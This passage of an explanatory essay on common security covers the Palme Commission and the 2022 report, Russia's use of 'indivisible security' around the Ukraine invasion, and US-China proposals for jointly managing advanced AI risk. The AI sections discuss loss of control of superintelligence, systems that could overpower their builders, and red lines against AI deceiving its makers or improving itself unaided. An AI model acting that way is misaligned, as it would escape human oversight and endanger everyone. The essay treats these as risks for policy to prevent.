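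Its publishers replaced the six principles of 1982 with six of their own.

| Principle of 2022 | Nearest principle of 1982 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| All people have a right to human security: freedom from fear and from want | All nations have a legitimate right to security | People take the place of nations, and poverty counts as a threat |
| Trust between nations and peoples is fundamental | None | The 1982 commission sought agreements that would not depend on trust |
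| Common security requires nuclear disarmament, strong limits on conventional weapons and lower military spending | Common security requires cuts in arms and limits on their quality | Nuclear disarmament and lower spending become conditions |
| Cooperation, multilateralism and the rule of law are crucial to solving global problems | None | A recommendation about institutions becomes a principle |
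| Dialogue, conflict prevention and confidence-building measures must replace force | Military force is not a legitimate way to settle disputes | The principle now names the alternatives to force |
| Regulation and law must cover new military technologies, including cyberspace, outer space and artificial intelligence | Limits on the quality of arms, in part | New fields of military competition |

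Three of the 1982 principles have no counterpart in the new list: restraint in national policy, the futility of military superiority, and the separation of arms talks from other disputes. They appear only in an annex that reprints the 1982 list. These principles covered how rivals should deal with each other while they remained rivals. The new list is closer to comprehensive security and offers less advice about a hostile nuclear power. One recommendation still keeps arms talks separate from other disputes, by calling for the United States and Russia to resume their strategic stability talks immediately. Washington had broken these off the day after the invasion.

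The sixth principle addresses military uses of artificial intelligence. The publishers wanted governments to prohibit autonomous weapons and automated command of nuclear forces. They argued that algorithms cannot reliably judge which targets are lawful, and that faster systems leave less time to recognize a false alarm. They did not discuss loss of control or the companies that train the most capable models. ChatGPT, which made such models widely known, was released seven months later.

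The 25 recommendations fall into four groups. The publishers proposed strengthening peace institutions through a "Helsinki II" process in 2025, fifty years after the original agreement, a UN peace conference every three years, and more authority for the General Assembly in security matters. They also asked regional bodies to discourage new military alliances and reassess existing ones. Their proposals on disarmament and development included a special session of the General Assembly in 2023 or 2024, where states would commit to cutting military spending by 2 per cent a year, which would lower it by about 18 per cent after ten years. Part of the money saved would go to development, climate measures and jobs outside the arms industry.

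On nuclear weapons, the publishers recommended reviving the INF Treaty, bringing the complete ban on nuclear tests into force, restoring the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, and getting every nuclear state to pledge not to use these weapons first. They also wanted to return to the Palme Commission's idea of a nuclear-free zone in Europe. The last group of recommendations, on new technologies, included a ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems and a timetable for banning hypersonic missiles, which are very fast and can change course in flight.

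Some of these proposals are precise enough for a government to act on, but others are not realistic as written. The publishers hoped to create 575 million jobs by 2030 by converting weapons industries to civilian work. Fewer than 30 million people serve in all the world's armed forces, so conversion could supply only a small part of those jobs.

### What it said about the war

The publishers were finishing their text when Russia invaded Ukraine. They called the invasion a "catastrophic breakdown in common security" and a flagrant violation of the UN Charter. They wanted an immediate ceasefire and peace settlement but did not propose terms. Elsewhere they described Ukraine as a centre of confrontation between Russia and "USA/NATO", and wrote that nuclear and military deterrence had failed to achieve peace.

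This was a clear condemnation, but it did not help governments decide what to do. A ceasefire in April 2022 would have left Russian forces on a large part of Ukraine's territory, and the publishers did not say whether Ukraine should accept that or whether other states should send it weapons. The 1982 commission had accepted defence against a real attack as legitimate. The publishers could have repeated this without abandoning any part of the doctrine, since common security never required a state under attack to show restraint.

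The claim about deterrence is also too broad. Deterrence did not protect Ukraine, which had no nuclear weapons and belonged to no military alliance, but it may well have kept Russia from attacking NATO members that were sending arms to Ukraine through Poland and Romania.

### What became of the recommendations

By late 2026 governments had carried out very few of the main recommendations. The General Assembly held no special session on disarmament in 2023 or 2024. SIPRI put world military spending at $2.7 trillion in 2024, 9.4 per cent more in real terms than in 2023 and about a fifth more than in 2021. Three years of the recommended cuts would instead have lowered it by 6 per cent. In June 2025 NATO members agreed to aim to spend 5 per cent of national output on defence and related items by 2035.

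Finland, which chaired the OSCE in 2025, marked the Helsinki anniversary with a one-day conference on 31 July, but no new process followed. Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in November 2023, and in August 2025 ended its self-imposed pause on deploying missiles the INF Treaty had banned. UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany declared that Iran was breaking the nuclear agreement.

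There were two partial exceptions, and the report probably caused neither. Five days after the report's launch, the General Assembly decided to hold a debate whenever a permanent member casts a veto in the Security Council, but Liechtenstein had been preparing that proposal since before the war. The World Social Summit that the publishers had wanted for 2025 took place in Doha that November, but the UN Secretary-General had already suggested it in 2021.

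Four and a half years after the 1982 report, Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik and discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. The later report compares poorly, but Palme's commission had also achieved little until a new Soviet leader took office.

### Moscow's use of "indivisible security"

The strongest evidence against common security is how Russia used the idea's vocabulary. On 28 January 2022, with troops massed around Ukraine, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, wrote to Western governments about the meaning of indivisible security. His letter, reprinted in the German journal Blätter's *Dokumente zum Zeitgeschehen*, called the principle fundamental to the whole European order and said that American and NATO replies two days earlier had revealed serious differences over it. The Barents Observer (2022) reported that Norway, Sweden and Finland also received the letter.

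Lavrov relied on paragraph 8 of the Istanbul charter, which affirms each state's freedom to choose its alliances or stay neutral, but also commits states not to strengthen their own security at the expense of others. He argued that this commitment limits the freedom to choose alliances, so a state may not join one that makes Russia less safe. Paragraph 8 ends by saying that no state may have a sphere of influence.

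The two parts of the paragraph are hard to reconcile in practice. If every alliance a neighbour joins counts as a gain at Russia's expense, the neighbour's freedom depends on Russian consent, but if none does, the promise to consider others means little. Graef and Kühn thought both sides had chosen the parts that suited them. Western governments read indivisible security mainly as the right to choose an alliance, while Moscow stressed the promise and left out human rights and the ban on using force. Graef and Kühn still agreed with the Western complaint that Russia was claiming a veto over NATO's enlargement.

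The Polish institute PISM argued against Lavrov in *Contested Interpretations of the Indivisibility of Security* (2022). It said NATO's growth cannot in itself violate the principle, because choosing an alliance is part of sovereignty. NATO had also taken Russian concerns into account in 1997, when it voluntarily limited the forces it would station in new member states. Many later changes in NATO's posture were responses to Russian aggression, such as the seizure of Crimea in 2014. The institute still saw room for talks on how states could ease their neighbours' worries about new weapons, troop deployments or alliance membership.

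This distinction between joining an alliance and stationing forces is close to the method of common security. Both sides can count, inspect and limit missile bases near a border. Joining an alliance is a political choice, and giving a rival control over it makes the neighbour less secure. The Palme Commission's first principle was that all nations have a right to security, and a Russian veto would uphold that right for Russia by denying it to Ukraine. Lavrov's reading therefore contradicts common security, though he could attempt it only because the language is vague. A powerful state can always describe a neighbour's independence as a danger to itself, and the principles contain no test for rejecting such a claim. *Indivisible Security and Collective Security Concepts* notes that some scholars consider indivisible security vague and even destructive.

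Russia had used this argument long before 2022. According to Zagorski, when Medvedev proposed a European security treaty, he criticized the "old line of bloc politics" and called Atlanticism obsolete. This history suggests that the grievance was more than a pretext invented for the war, although a country can have a sincere grievance and still make unacceptable demands.

The exchange of letters ended quickly. Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief, answered for all 27 member states on 10 February. In *Russia* (2022), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), he repeated an offer of talks and said that only those who wanted to divide the EU would question a joint reply. Lavrov had asked each country for an answer. He complained of receiving "two small pieces of paper", one from Borrell and one from Stoltenberg, according to Interfax's *Lavrov describes replies to Russia's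 request regarding indivisible security interpretation as unsatisfactory* (2022). On 21 February he told Putin that the West would not take up Russia's main proposals, above all an end to NATO's eastward growth, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov's remarks and answers to questions* (2022). Russia invaded three days later. On 1 March, with Russian columns outside Kyiv, Lavrov was still calling on the United States and its allies to respect indivisible security, as Interfax reported in *Lavrov urges U.S., allies to abide by obligations on indivisible security principle* (2022).

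### Did Russia act from fear?

Writers still disagree about whether common security could have helped prevent the war, which depends on whether Russia would have settled for safety. Two weeks into the invasion, the Brussels research institute CEPS (2022) published a commentary arguing that an agreement to pause NATO's expansion would have been far better than the death and destruction in Ukraine. The commentary faulted Western governments for refusing on principle to discuss Ukraine's status, even to test Putin's intentions.

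Such a test would have been useful, since a Russian refusal would have revealed something about Russia's aims. But much of what Russia did is hard to explain by fear of NATO. In 2022 Ukraine had no prospect of joining soon. On the day Lavrov made his report, Putin gave a long speech that treated Ukraine as a creation of Soviet Russia and part of Russia's history. In September 2022 he declared four more Ukrainian regions to be Russian territory. Finland's accession in April 2023 roughly doubled NATO's land border with Russia, but Putin had said beforehand that Finnish and Swedish membership posed no direct threat, as long as NATO did not move military infrastructure there. A government whose chief fear was NATO on its borders would probably have reacted more strongly.

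Fear and ambition can also reinforce each other. Graef and Kühn describe a trap in which Russia lacks the economic strength to attract its neighbours, so it tries to gain recognition as a great power by coercing them, which drives them towards NATO and the EU. Part of this looks like a security dilemma, but reassuring Russia about NATO's forces would not end the trap, because Russia also worries about losing influence and status.

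### Sweden joins NATO

Sweden and Finland applied to join NATO on 18 May 2022, less than a month after the launch of the report whose publishers had asked governments to reassess their alliances. According to International IDEA's *Sweden officially joins NATO* (2024), 269 of the 349 members of the Swedish parliament supported the step. Turkey and Hungary delayed Sweden's accession until early 2024. Sweden became the 32nd member on 7 March, ending what Cook (2024) describes as decades of postwar neutrality and centuries of broader non-alignment.

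The Swedish government that applied to join NATO was Social Democratic. This was Palme's own party, and it had reaffirmed non-alignment at its congress only six months before. The application rejected non-alignment but not common security, though critics understandably cite it as a rejection of Palme's ideas by the people most attached to them. Palme's foreign policy combined the two, but common security did not require non-alignment, and even Bahr's proposal had left both alliances in place.

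After nuclear-armed Russia attacked Ukraine, which belonged to no alliance, Sweden's government, which had long believed in dialogue, sought an alliance that would oblige other states to fight on its side. Lavrov's reading of indivisible security would have denied Sweden that option. Anyone who hopes to revive common security in Europe has to leave states like Sweden free to choose an alliance, or they will have reason to regard the doctrine as a threat.

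### The case against returning to the idea

*Building European Security Against Russia* (Raik and Hurt 2022), written for an Estonian research institute, argued that Russia no longer considered itself bound by agreed norms and was using extensive force to impose its own order. It drew the most direct conclusion from the invasion by making its first of seven recommendations to strengthen Europe's security architecture without Russia. Trusting the wrong assurance would be far more dangerous for Estonia, which borders Russia and was once part of the Soviet Union, than it would have been for Sweden in 1982.

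Ukraine's history supports them. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised in return to respect its borders. Ukraine never had full control of those weapons, so its sacrifice was smaller than the number of warheads suggests. But it still showed restraint and received 1 in the payoffs of the earlier example. Verification would not have helped, because everyone could see that Russia had broken its promise in 2014.

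The critics argue that common security assumes both sides respect borders. The 1982 commission did assume this for Europe, where neither alliance had tried to move the dividing line by force for decades. Its members expected states to keep agreements that served their own interests. The invasion has brought Russia hundreds of thousands of casualties, heavy sanctions and a larger NATO, and an outside observer would hardly say this served Russia's interests. The commission's reasoning fails if a leader misjudges the consequences of a war or wants territory enough to accept them.

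Paikin and Kimmage (2022), in *Can we ever build a common European home?*, took a middle position. They thought the Western powers would have to rely on deterrence for now because the vision of a shared European home had crumbled, but they still wanted governments to keep the more flexible and accepting approach to European security that they associated with the 1990s. On the Russian side, PIR Center's *Security Across the Eurasian Space* also treats the Euro-Atlantic concept as having collapsed and looks to a Eurasian order instead. Many strategists on both sides no longer seek a shared Euro-Atlantic framework, which would need both to take part.

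### The case for keeping it

Defenders answer that the Palme Commission wrote for a time at least as hostile as this one. Soviet troops were in Afghanistan when it met, and Poland was under martial law when it finished. Hans Dahlgren, who had worked for the commission and was later a Swedish minister, told the publishers of the 2022 report that the commission's main achievement was to show "right in the middle of the Cold War" that rivals must seek security together. The Olof Palme International Center (2022) presented the report by calling Russia's aggression a reminder of what can happen when the world order fails, and asked whether Palme's concept could help bring the world back from the brink.

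This defence works best when it is limited to nuclear war. The 2021 announcement of the new commission, which Gromyko's Institute of Europe posted, said a strength of common security was that states with opposing interests elsewhere can recognize one problem they share. It added that the United States, Russia and China needed only to see that a war with weapons of mass destruction would be equally devastating for all of them. They do not have to be friends or share an idea of Europe to see that.

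Events in the war support this narrower claim. Putin raised the alert level of his nuclear forces three days after the invasion. Within a week, American and Russian commanders had opened a telephone line to prevent accidental clashes between their forces. In November 2022 the director of the CIA met his Russian counterpart in Ankara to warn him about the consequences of using nuclear weapons. Russia was killing Ukrainian soldiers and the United States was supplying weapons that killed Russian ones, yet the two governments still cooperated to avoid a nuclear war. These contacts show that their common interest survived a war of conquest. They do not show that common security and deterrence are rivals in practice, because the Ankara meeting was also an act of deterrence.

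In *Common Security and Arms Control*, Collins (2024) asked a Canadian policy conference whether states could eliminate nuclear weapons while keeping their present competitive security arrangements. If the answer is no, abolition must wait for a political settlement with Russia, which the war has made more distant. Hotlines, data exchanges and limits on weapon numbers require much less than a settlement, as the superpowers showed in the 1970s.

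The shared fear of nuclear war did not restrain both sides equally, a difficulty that defenders of common security seldom address. Russia could invade a country outside NATO partly because it expected nobody to fight a nuclear power directly, and its threats made Western governments hesitate to send tanks, long-range missiles and aircraft. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox. When both sides are sure that neither will risk all-out war, the bolder one may feel freer to start smaller wars. A government that announces its commitment to joint survival may invite more such pressure.

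The Palme Commission wanted a balance of conventional forces alongside nuclear restraint. Such a balance would reduce this temptation, but Europe did not have one along Ukraine's border in 2022.

### What the war refutes

The war most clearly discredits the 1990s belief that Russia had already joined a community whose members would not attack each other. It also refutes any version of common security in which a state can rely on reassurance without strong defences. This objection does not apply to Møller's version, which includes strong defences. The war is also strong evidence against the assumption that a government will keep an agreement because it would suffer for breaking it.

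The commission's central argument was about states that can destroy each other, and Ukraine could not destroy Russia. The argument does apply to Russia and the United States, which each still had several thousand nuclear warheads in 2026, with no treaty limiting them. Neither could protect itself against the other's missiles, and neither attacked the other. Deterrence is enough to explain why they have not done so thus far, and the war offers no evidence that common security would have done better. But the war has not changed the fact that neither country can make itself safe alone.

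## Who has proposed common security for advanced AI?

Few writers outside China apply the term "common security" to advanced AI. The publishers of the 2022 report did so only for AI's military uses. Several others have followed all or part of the Palme Commission's reasoning without using the term. The Chinese government uses the term regularly in its AI policy, but with a different meaning.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) comes closest to the Palme Commission's 1982 claim, arguing that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, would endanger even the country that won it. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) proposed that the United States and China make a deal on the worst dangers of AI while continuing to compete. Brundage previously worked on policy at OpenAI.

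Other proposals start from a danger to all countries and deal less with rivalry. In 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Venice and called AI safety a global public good. Nathan Gardels published their recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In *The Essential Convergence* (2026), Sundeep Waslekar and his team at the Strategic Foresight Group, the research organisation he heads in Mumbai, proposed a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks and wrote of a "common safety architecture". Thomas Greminger recommended the compact in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). Greminger directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) and was secretary general of the OSCE from 2017 to 2020, but his essay does not use the OSCE's phrase "common and comprehensive security".

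| Proposal | Shared danger | Joint step | Nuclear precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | A race that leads to war, loss of control or the end of democracy at home | A verified agreement not to build superintelligence | The US-Soviet statement on strategic stability of 1990 |
| Brundage and Werner | Loss of control, attacks by rogue actors, escalation between the two powers | A bilateral deal whose terms each side can check | Hotlines, arms treaties and joint measurements of nuclear tests |
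| Scientists in Venice | Loss of control and malicious use | An international body for safety authorities, limits on dangerous systems, research funds | The Pugwash conferences, in Gardels's comparison |
| Strategic Foresight Group | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, loss of control | A compact on minimum safeguards | The first atomic test and arms control agreements |
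| Greminger | Broadly the same dangers, and a higher risk of nuclear war | The same compact | Non-proliferation |

### A different idea of winning

In military strategy, a theory of victory describes what winning would consist of and how to get there. People who work on AI governance have borrowed the term. For them, it describes a world where the danger of an AI catastrophe is negligible and stays so for centuries, and where people are free to decide what future they want, along with a believable way to reach that world.

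On this definition a lead over China is not a victory, though American politicians often treat it as one. In July 2026 Trump told reporters that whoever won the AI race was "probably going to win, period", a remark Greminger criticizes. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing AI as capable as people through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that year that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and spoke of an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union dissolved. Katzke and Futerman think such phrases give Chinese and Russian leaders good reason to fear an American project. Getting ahead also does not make a country's own systems safe. Senator Ted Cruz showed an extreme concern with relative gains when he said that if there had to be killer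 robots, he would rather they were American, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*.

Candidates for a theory of victory include a moratorium on AI beyond a certain level, a single well-controlled AI system or agency that enforces safety on everyone, and defensive uses of AI that stay ahead of offensive ones. A moratorium comes closest to common security because it needs the rivals' consent and protects them all. A single enforcing system could be run by a joint authority, but it could also bring final victory to whichever country built it first. Defensive AI resembles the non-offensive defence that Møller proposed for armies, since a government could adopt it alone and give its rival less to fear. Mutual assured destruction does not qualify, because it works only as long as every leader behaves rationally.

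The five proposals share the commission's aim of rivals surviving side by side, but most do not describe a lasting solution. A compact on safeguards would lower the risk but leave open how people would stay safe beside systems more capable than themselves. Katzke and Futerman do propose a lasting arrangement, though it would hold only as long as every capable country kept to their agreement.

### Why a race might defeat itself

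Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions made by people who favour a race. The first is that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, including the power to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrent. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these assumptions, but ask what else follows from them.

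The rival in such a race understands the stakes too. If an American superintelligence would put China at America's mercy, Chinese leaders would have reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, even at the risk of war. The United States could escape this danger if China failed to see the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. A project this size would also be hard to keep secret. China might hold back because it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that nobody had time for safety. China could also steal the American work, which would erase the American lead.

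A second consequence is a greater risk of losing control. An advantage is decisive only if a system improves too quickly for anyone to catch up, and that speed gives engineers the least time to learn to control the system. A system that can defeat every other army can also defeat the army of the country that built it. Even an obedient system is dangerous, because the few people who command it could overpower their own courts and legislature.

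The nuclear precedent is a joint statement of June 1990 in which the United States and the Soviet Union sought to remove incentives for a first strike by prioritizing weapons that could survive one. Superintelligence that could find and destroy those weapons would undo this arrangement.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does but will race if it expects the other to race. This dilemma has the same structure as the earlier example in which the Palme Commission was right about superiority, but the differences between the outcomes are larger. Katzke and Futerman's payoffs for one state are below, with the column player's figure read first to match their description.

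| This state's choice | If the rival cooperates | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is again the chance that the rival holds back, cooperation is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 1 + *p*. Cooperation is therefore at least as good as racing when *p* is at least one ninth (about 11 per cent), compared with one half in the earlier example. With these numbers, a government should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably cheat, so verification could be far from perfect.

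The result depends heavily on the 2, the value of racing alone. Katzke and Futerman set it low because the winner must avoid a war, keep control of its system and preserve its own form of government. With an independent 70 per cent chance of managing each, it would have about a 34 per cent chance of managing all three. A more confident government might value racing alone at 9, and would then hold back only if it thought the rival at least 50 per cent likely to cooperate. If it valued racing alone at 11, it would race whatever the rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. People who favour a race can therefore accept the logic but dispute the value given to racing alone.

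Katzke and Futerman concede that a government might race even if it feared for humanity's survival. In their example, American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they do not. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so they go ahead. An arrangement that lowered the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

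Katzke and Futerman's argument has the same weak point as the commission's. They expect governments to keep the agreement because breaking it would be irrational, and they suggest that fear of war may be all the enforcement it needs. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a reason not to rely on either. Their argument also covers only superintelligence. If AI strengthens armies gradually, other countries can catch up, and neither the argument for the race nor theirs against it applies. They think a treaty on AI in general would be unworkable because AI's civilian and military uses are almost impossible to tell apart.

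An essay in the online magazine Persuasion similarly argues that no country gains if any country, itself included, builds a technology able to overpower every government. It proposes a moratorium whose members would use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against any outsider that tried to build superintelligence. A coalition of this kind would be closer to non-proliferation than to an agreement between enemies.

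### Reassurance alongside competition

Brundage and Werner expect China to obtain very powerful AI whatever Washington does. They think American export controls on chips have slowed Chinese companies but also led them to do more with less. Building larger models will not preserve the American lead forever either, since ten times the computing power brings much less than ten times the performance. Their view is close to the commission's view that superiority does not last. But they still want the United States to lead, while the commission wanted rivals to aim for parity.

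They are unusually frank about relative gains. They argue that the two countries agree on the extreme outcomes because both want humanity to survive, but that their interests diverge over how AI's benefits and power are distributed in the outcomes between those extremes. They recommend what they call a dual-track strategy of competing while cooperating on catastrophic risks.

Their most distinctive proposal is that Washington should reassure Beijing that it does not intend to use AI to undermine Communist Party rule. Otherwise, they fear, Chinese leaders might neglect safety, bring forward an invasion of Taiwan or concentrate their AI industry in a single national champion. The commission's first principle was that every state has a right to security, whatever its ideology. This proposal applies that principle to a government that fears losing power at home as well as being attacked.

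Nobody can count or inspect such a promise. Brundage and Werner suggest that the United States could support it by spending money on security work that helps everyone, such as repairing flaws in open-source software. This would be a friendly but inexpensive gesture, and it would not remove anything that Chinese leaders fear. For firmer commitments, they suggest computing power as something each side could track, and they point to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

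Michael Mazarr also makes assurance central in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for a project of RAND, an American research institute. He proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. His approach is an alternative to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which states would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance.

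Some plans use the methods of arms control for a purpose other than common security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) draws on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it mainly proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and companies to develop the most advanced models. The partnership would exclude adversaries for fear of espionage. Monitoring like that of the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons would assure them that it had no secret training runs. Adversaries would be better informed than under deterrence alone, but the partnership would still seek the superiority that the Palme Commission rejected.

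### Dangers that neither rival intends

The Palme Commission worried mainly about what the superpowers might do to each other. Waslekar, Greminger and the scientists in Venice are more concerned with harm that neither Washington nor Beijing wants. If a terrorist uses an AI model to design a pathogen, the two governments can work together against a common enemy without depending on each other's restraint. This danger therefore calls for cooperation, but not for common security in the 1982 sense.

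Loss of control is closer to that sense, and it could begin by accident in either country. The compact is meant to prevent both loss of control and AI systems that enable weapons of mass destruction, according to *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* by ICT4Peace, a foundation that helped to launch Waslekar's report. ICT4Peace quotes the report as saying that a failure in one country could harm all the others. If so, each government depends on its rival's competence as well as its intentions.

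Waslekar compares this danger to the first atomic test, in July 1945. According to Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026), the report recalls that the physicist Arthur Compton had asked whether the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Scientists judged the risk vanishingly small. Waslekar's team concludes that developers should have to show that dangerous systems are under control, rather than others having to prove that they are not. Katzke and Futerman also cite Compton, who said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. The comparison supports caution, but the physicists could calculate their risk, and nobody has an equivalent calculation for superintelligence.

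The compact would have five parts:

- an accord on unacceptable uses of AI
- common standards for identifying extreme risks
- an exchange for reporting incidents and near misses
- an insurance facility whose underwriters would insist on safety standards
- a two-key system, under which the most dangerous scientific models would need approval from the developer and from an independent body

Waslekar told the launch meeting that governments could classify models as high-risk based on the amount of computation used to train them, and suggested a threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ arithmetic operations.

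He also wants countries that build no frontier models to take part by refusing to buy unsafe ones or let them in. The Strategic Foresight Group calls this demand-side governance and names Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as countries with this kind of influence. Sweden had no comparable influence in 1982, when Palme could only try to persuade the superpowers.

The best evidence for the compact is that governments have begun to adopt similar rules. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that South Korean rules, a Chinese framework and a draft American law all use thresholds near 10²⁶ operations, and that several governments want models tested before release. This shows that they share some fears, but it is weaker evidence that they would protect one another, because a country that tests its own models also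 protects its own citizens, whatever its rival does. The American measure, an executive order of June 2026, only invites companies to give the government access for up to 30 days before release.

The scientists in Venice wanted stronger measures. Developers would have to convince their own governments that a system would not cross agreed limits, such as deceiving its makers or improving itself without human help. An international body would make sure countries adopted minimum standards, and funding for independent research on safety and verification would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development. Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that by September 2026 the leading American companies were intensely focused on using AI to develop better AI, and Chinese companies were working on it too.

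Calling AI safety a public good also makes the problem more like the prisoner's dilemma than the trust dilemma. People benefit from a public good whether or not they contribute to it, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. A country might then gain by racing ahead while its rival stops to run tests. The scientists' remedies fit this view, since they include penalties such as closing markets to countries that ignore the standards.

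Gardels compares these meetings with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West had met since 1957, and credits those conferences with influencing several arms control treaties. But the Pugwash scientists addressed governments that owned the weapons, whereas the most capable AI models mostly belong to companies.

Of these proposals, Greminger's depends least on good relations between the rivals. He thinks a shared instinct for self-preservation may be enough to bring them together, and notes that states with opposing views have cooperated on the ozone layer, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation. Only the last involved rivals' weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly kept other countries from acquiring the nuclear weapons the superpowers already had. The treaty shows that the superpowers could cooperate against a danger from third parties,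 but it did not make either limit its own arsenal.

*The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), from the University of Technology Sydney, argues even more modestly that the United States has a national security interest in AI safety that does not require it to trust China, share its models or slow down. The argument keeps the commission's appeal to self-interest but leaves out its demand for restraint.

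### China's official formula

Xi Jinping set out a vision of "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security" at a summit of Asian states in Shanghai in May 2014. He defined common security as respecting and ensuring the security of every country. Comprehensive security meant attention to non-military as well as military threats, cooperative security meant dialogue, and sustainable security meant development as a basis of lasting security. He said that strengthening alliances aimed at third parties did not help common security. On 21 April 2022 he made the formula the first commitment of his Global Security Initiative. The initiative also endorsed indivisible security, the principle that Lavrov had invoked before the invasion of Ukraine.

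Chinese officials have used the formula in their texts on AI. In December 2021, China submitted a position paper on military AI to a UN weapons conference, urging countries to adopt this vision of security and to refrain from seeking absolute military advantage. The formula also appears in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and the AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, both times alongside a call to give equal weight to development and security. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the phrase can cover faulty AI models as well as hostile armies.

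Palme and Xi both say that a state should not seek safety at the expense of others. But the Palme Commission was writing about adversaries able to destroy each other, and it drew practical conclusions about parity, arms cuts and inspections. Xi addresses all countries, and the Chinese texts on AI do not offer limits on China's own development or inspections of its laboratories. The 2023 initiative instead opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies, which is plainly a criticism of American export controls. The commission left NATO and the Warsaw Pact in place, while Xi has used his formula to argue against America's alliances since 2014.

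Beijing also uses "security" more broadly than the Palme Commission, which meant mainly safety from attack. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), a comparison of public statements, found that experts in both countries recognize some of the same concrete dangers, but that Chinese discussions also include AI content that might incite people to subvert state power. Chan writes that Chinese policymakers worry about deepfakes of political leaders and about chatbots setting off a mass movement against the party. In this broader sense, Brundage and Werner's promise not to undermine party rule would itself contribute to common security.

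The 2021 paper's line against absolute military advantage is the closest to the Palme Commission, which rejected military superiority. CBS News reported that Xi warned of a "loss of control" of AI in June 2026 and called on countries the following month to work together to keep it under human control. But Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment says Beijing rejects a slowdown and sees one as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. Governments that are behind in AI have reason to distrust any limit that would keep them behind.

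The commission's answer to this problem was parity. Katzke and Futerman's agreement would create parity in superintelligence because neither side would have any, as with the missiles banned by the INF Treaty. The other proposals do not describe what equality in AI would look like.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, rejects the comparison with the Cold War because he thinks nobody could verify Chinese promises. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, as quoted in the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). If he is right, the United States and China could arm in secret, and the commission's argument against superiority would be much weaker. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would need data centres too large to conceal.

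Others accept that the danger is shared but prefer a different comparison, as in Yang's (2026) *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*. Unlike a missile, which a government must launch, a pathogen can escape from a laboratory by accident. The comparison with disease therefore suits loss of control better, and it favours early warning and laboratory standards over equal arsenals. It is less helpful when a government wants AI for military advantage, because states seldom expect to gain from an epidemic.

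Eoin McNamara's 2024 paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, collected several objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Governments tightly control nuclear weapons, while private industry develops AI, and others can copy much of it cheaply once it exists. AI also promises better medicine and cleaner energy, so restraint would mean giving up more benefits than nuclear disarmament would. Some experts see little hard evidence that AI threatens human existence, and think the comparison distracts from more likely problems such as failures in national infrastructure.

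He nevertheless thinks that critics and supporters have both looked at too few Cold War ideas. He recommends, for example, graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, in which one power takes a voluntary step and keeps encouraging others to respond. He suggests the European Union might go first, because it cares less about military advantage than the United States, China or Russia. But the EU is well behind the United States and China in AI, so its restraint, unlike Gorbachev's withdrawal of tank divisions, would remove little that either of them fears.

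## What have the United States and China agreed on AI?

Between May 2024 and November 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI, to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to keep people in charge of some military decisions. They have not agreed to limit any model, chip or data centre. The steps they agreed on are all confidence-building measures, and most are vaguer than the Cold War measures they resemble.

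### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping first discussed AI at a summit in 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for talks devoted to it. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a specialist channel for managing risks. Chinese officials seem to have seen them as another way to support the whole relationship, as climate talks had been. They also protested in Geneva against American restrictions on China's AI industry, and the governments issued no joint statement.

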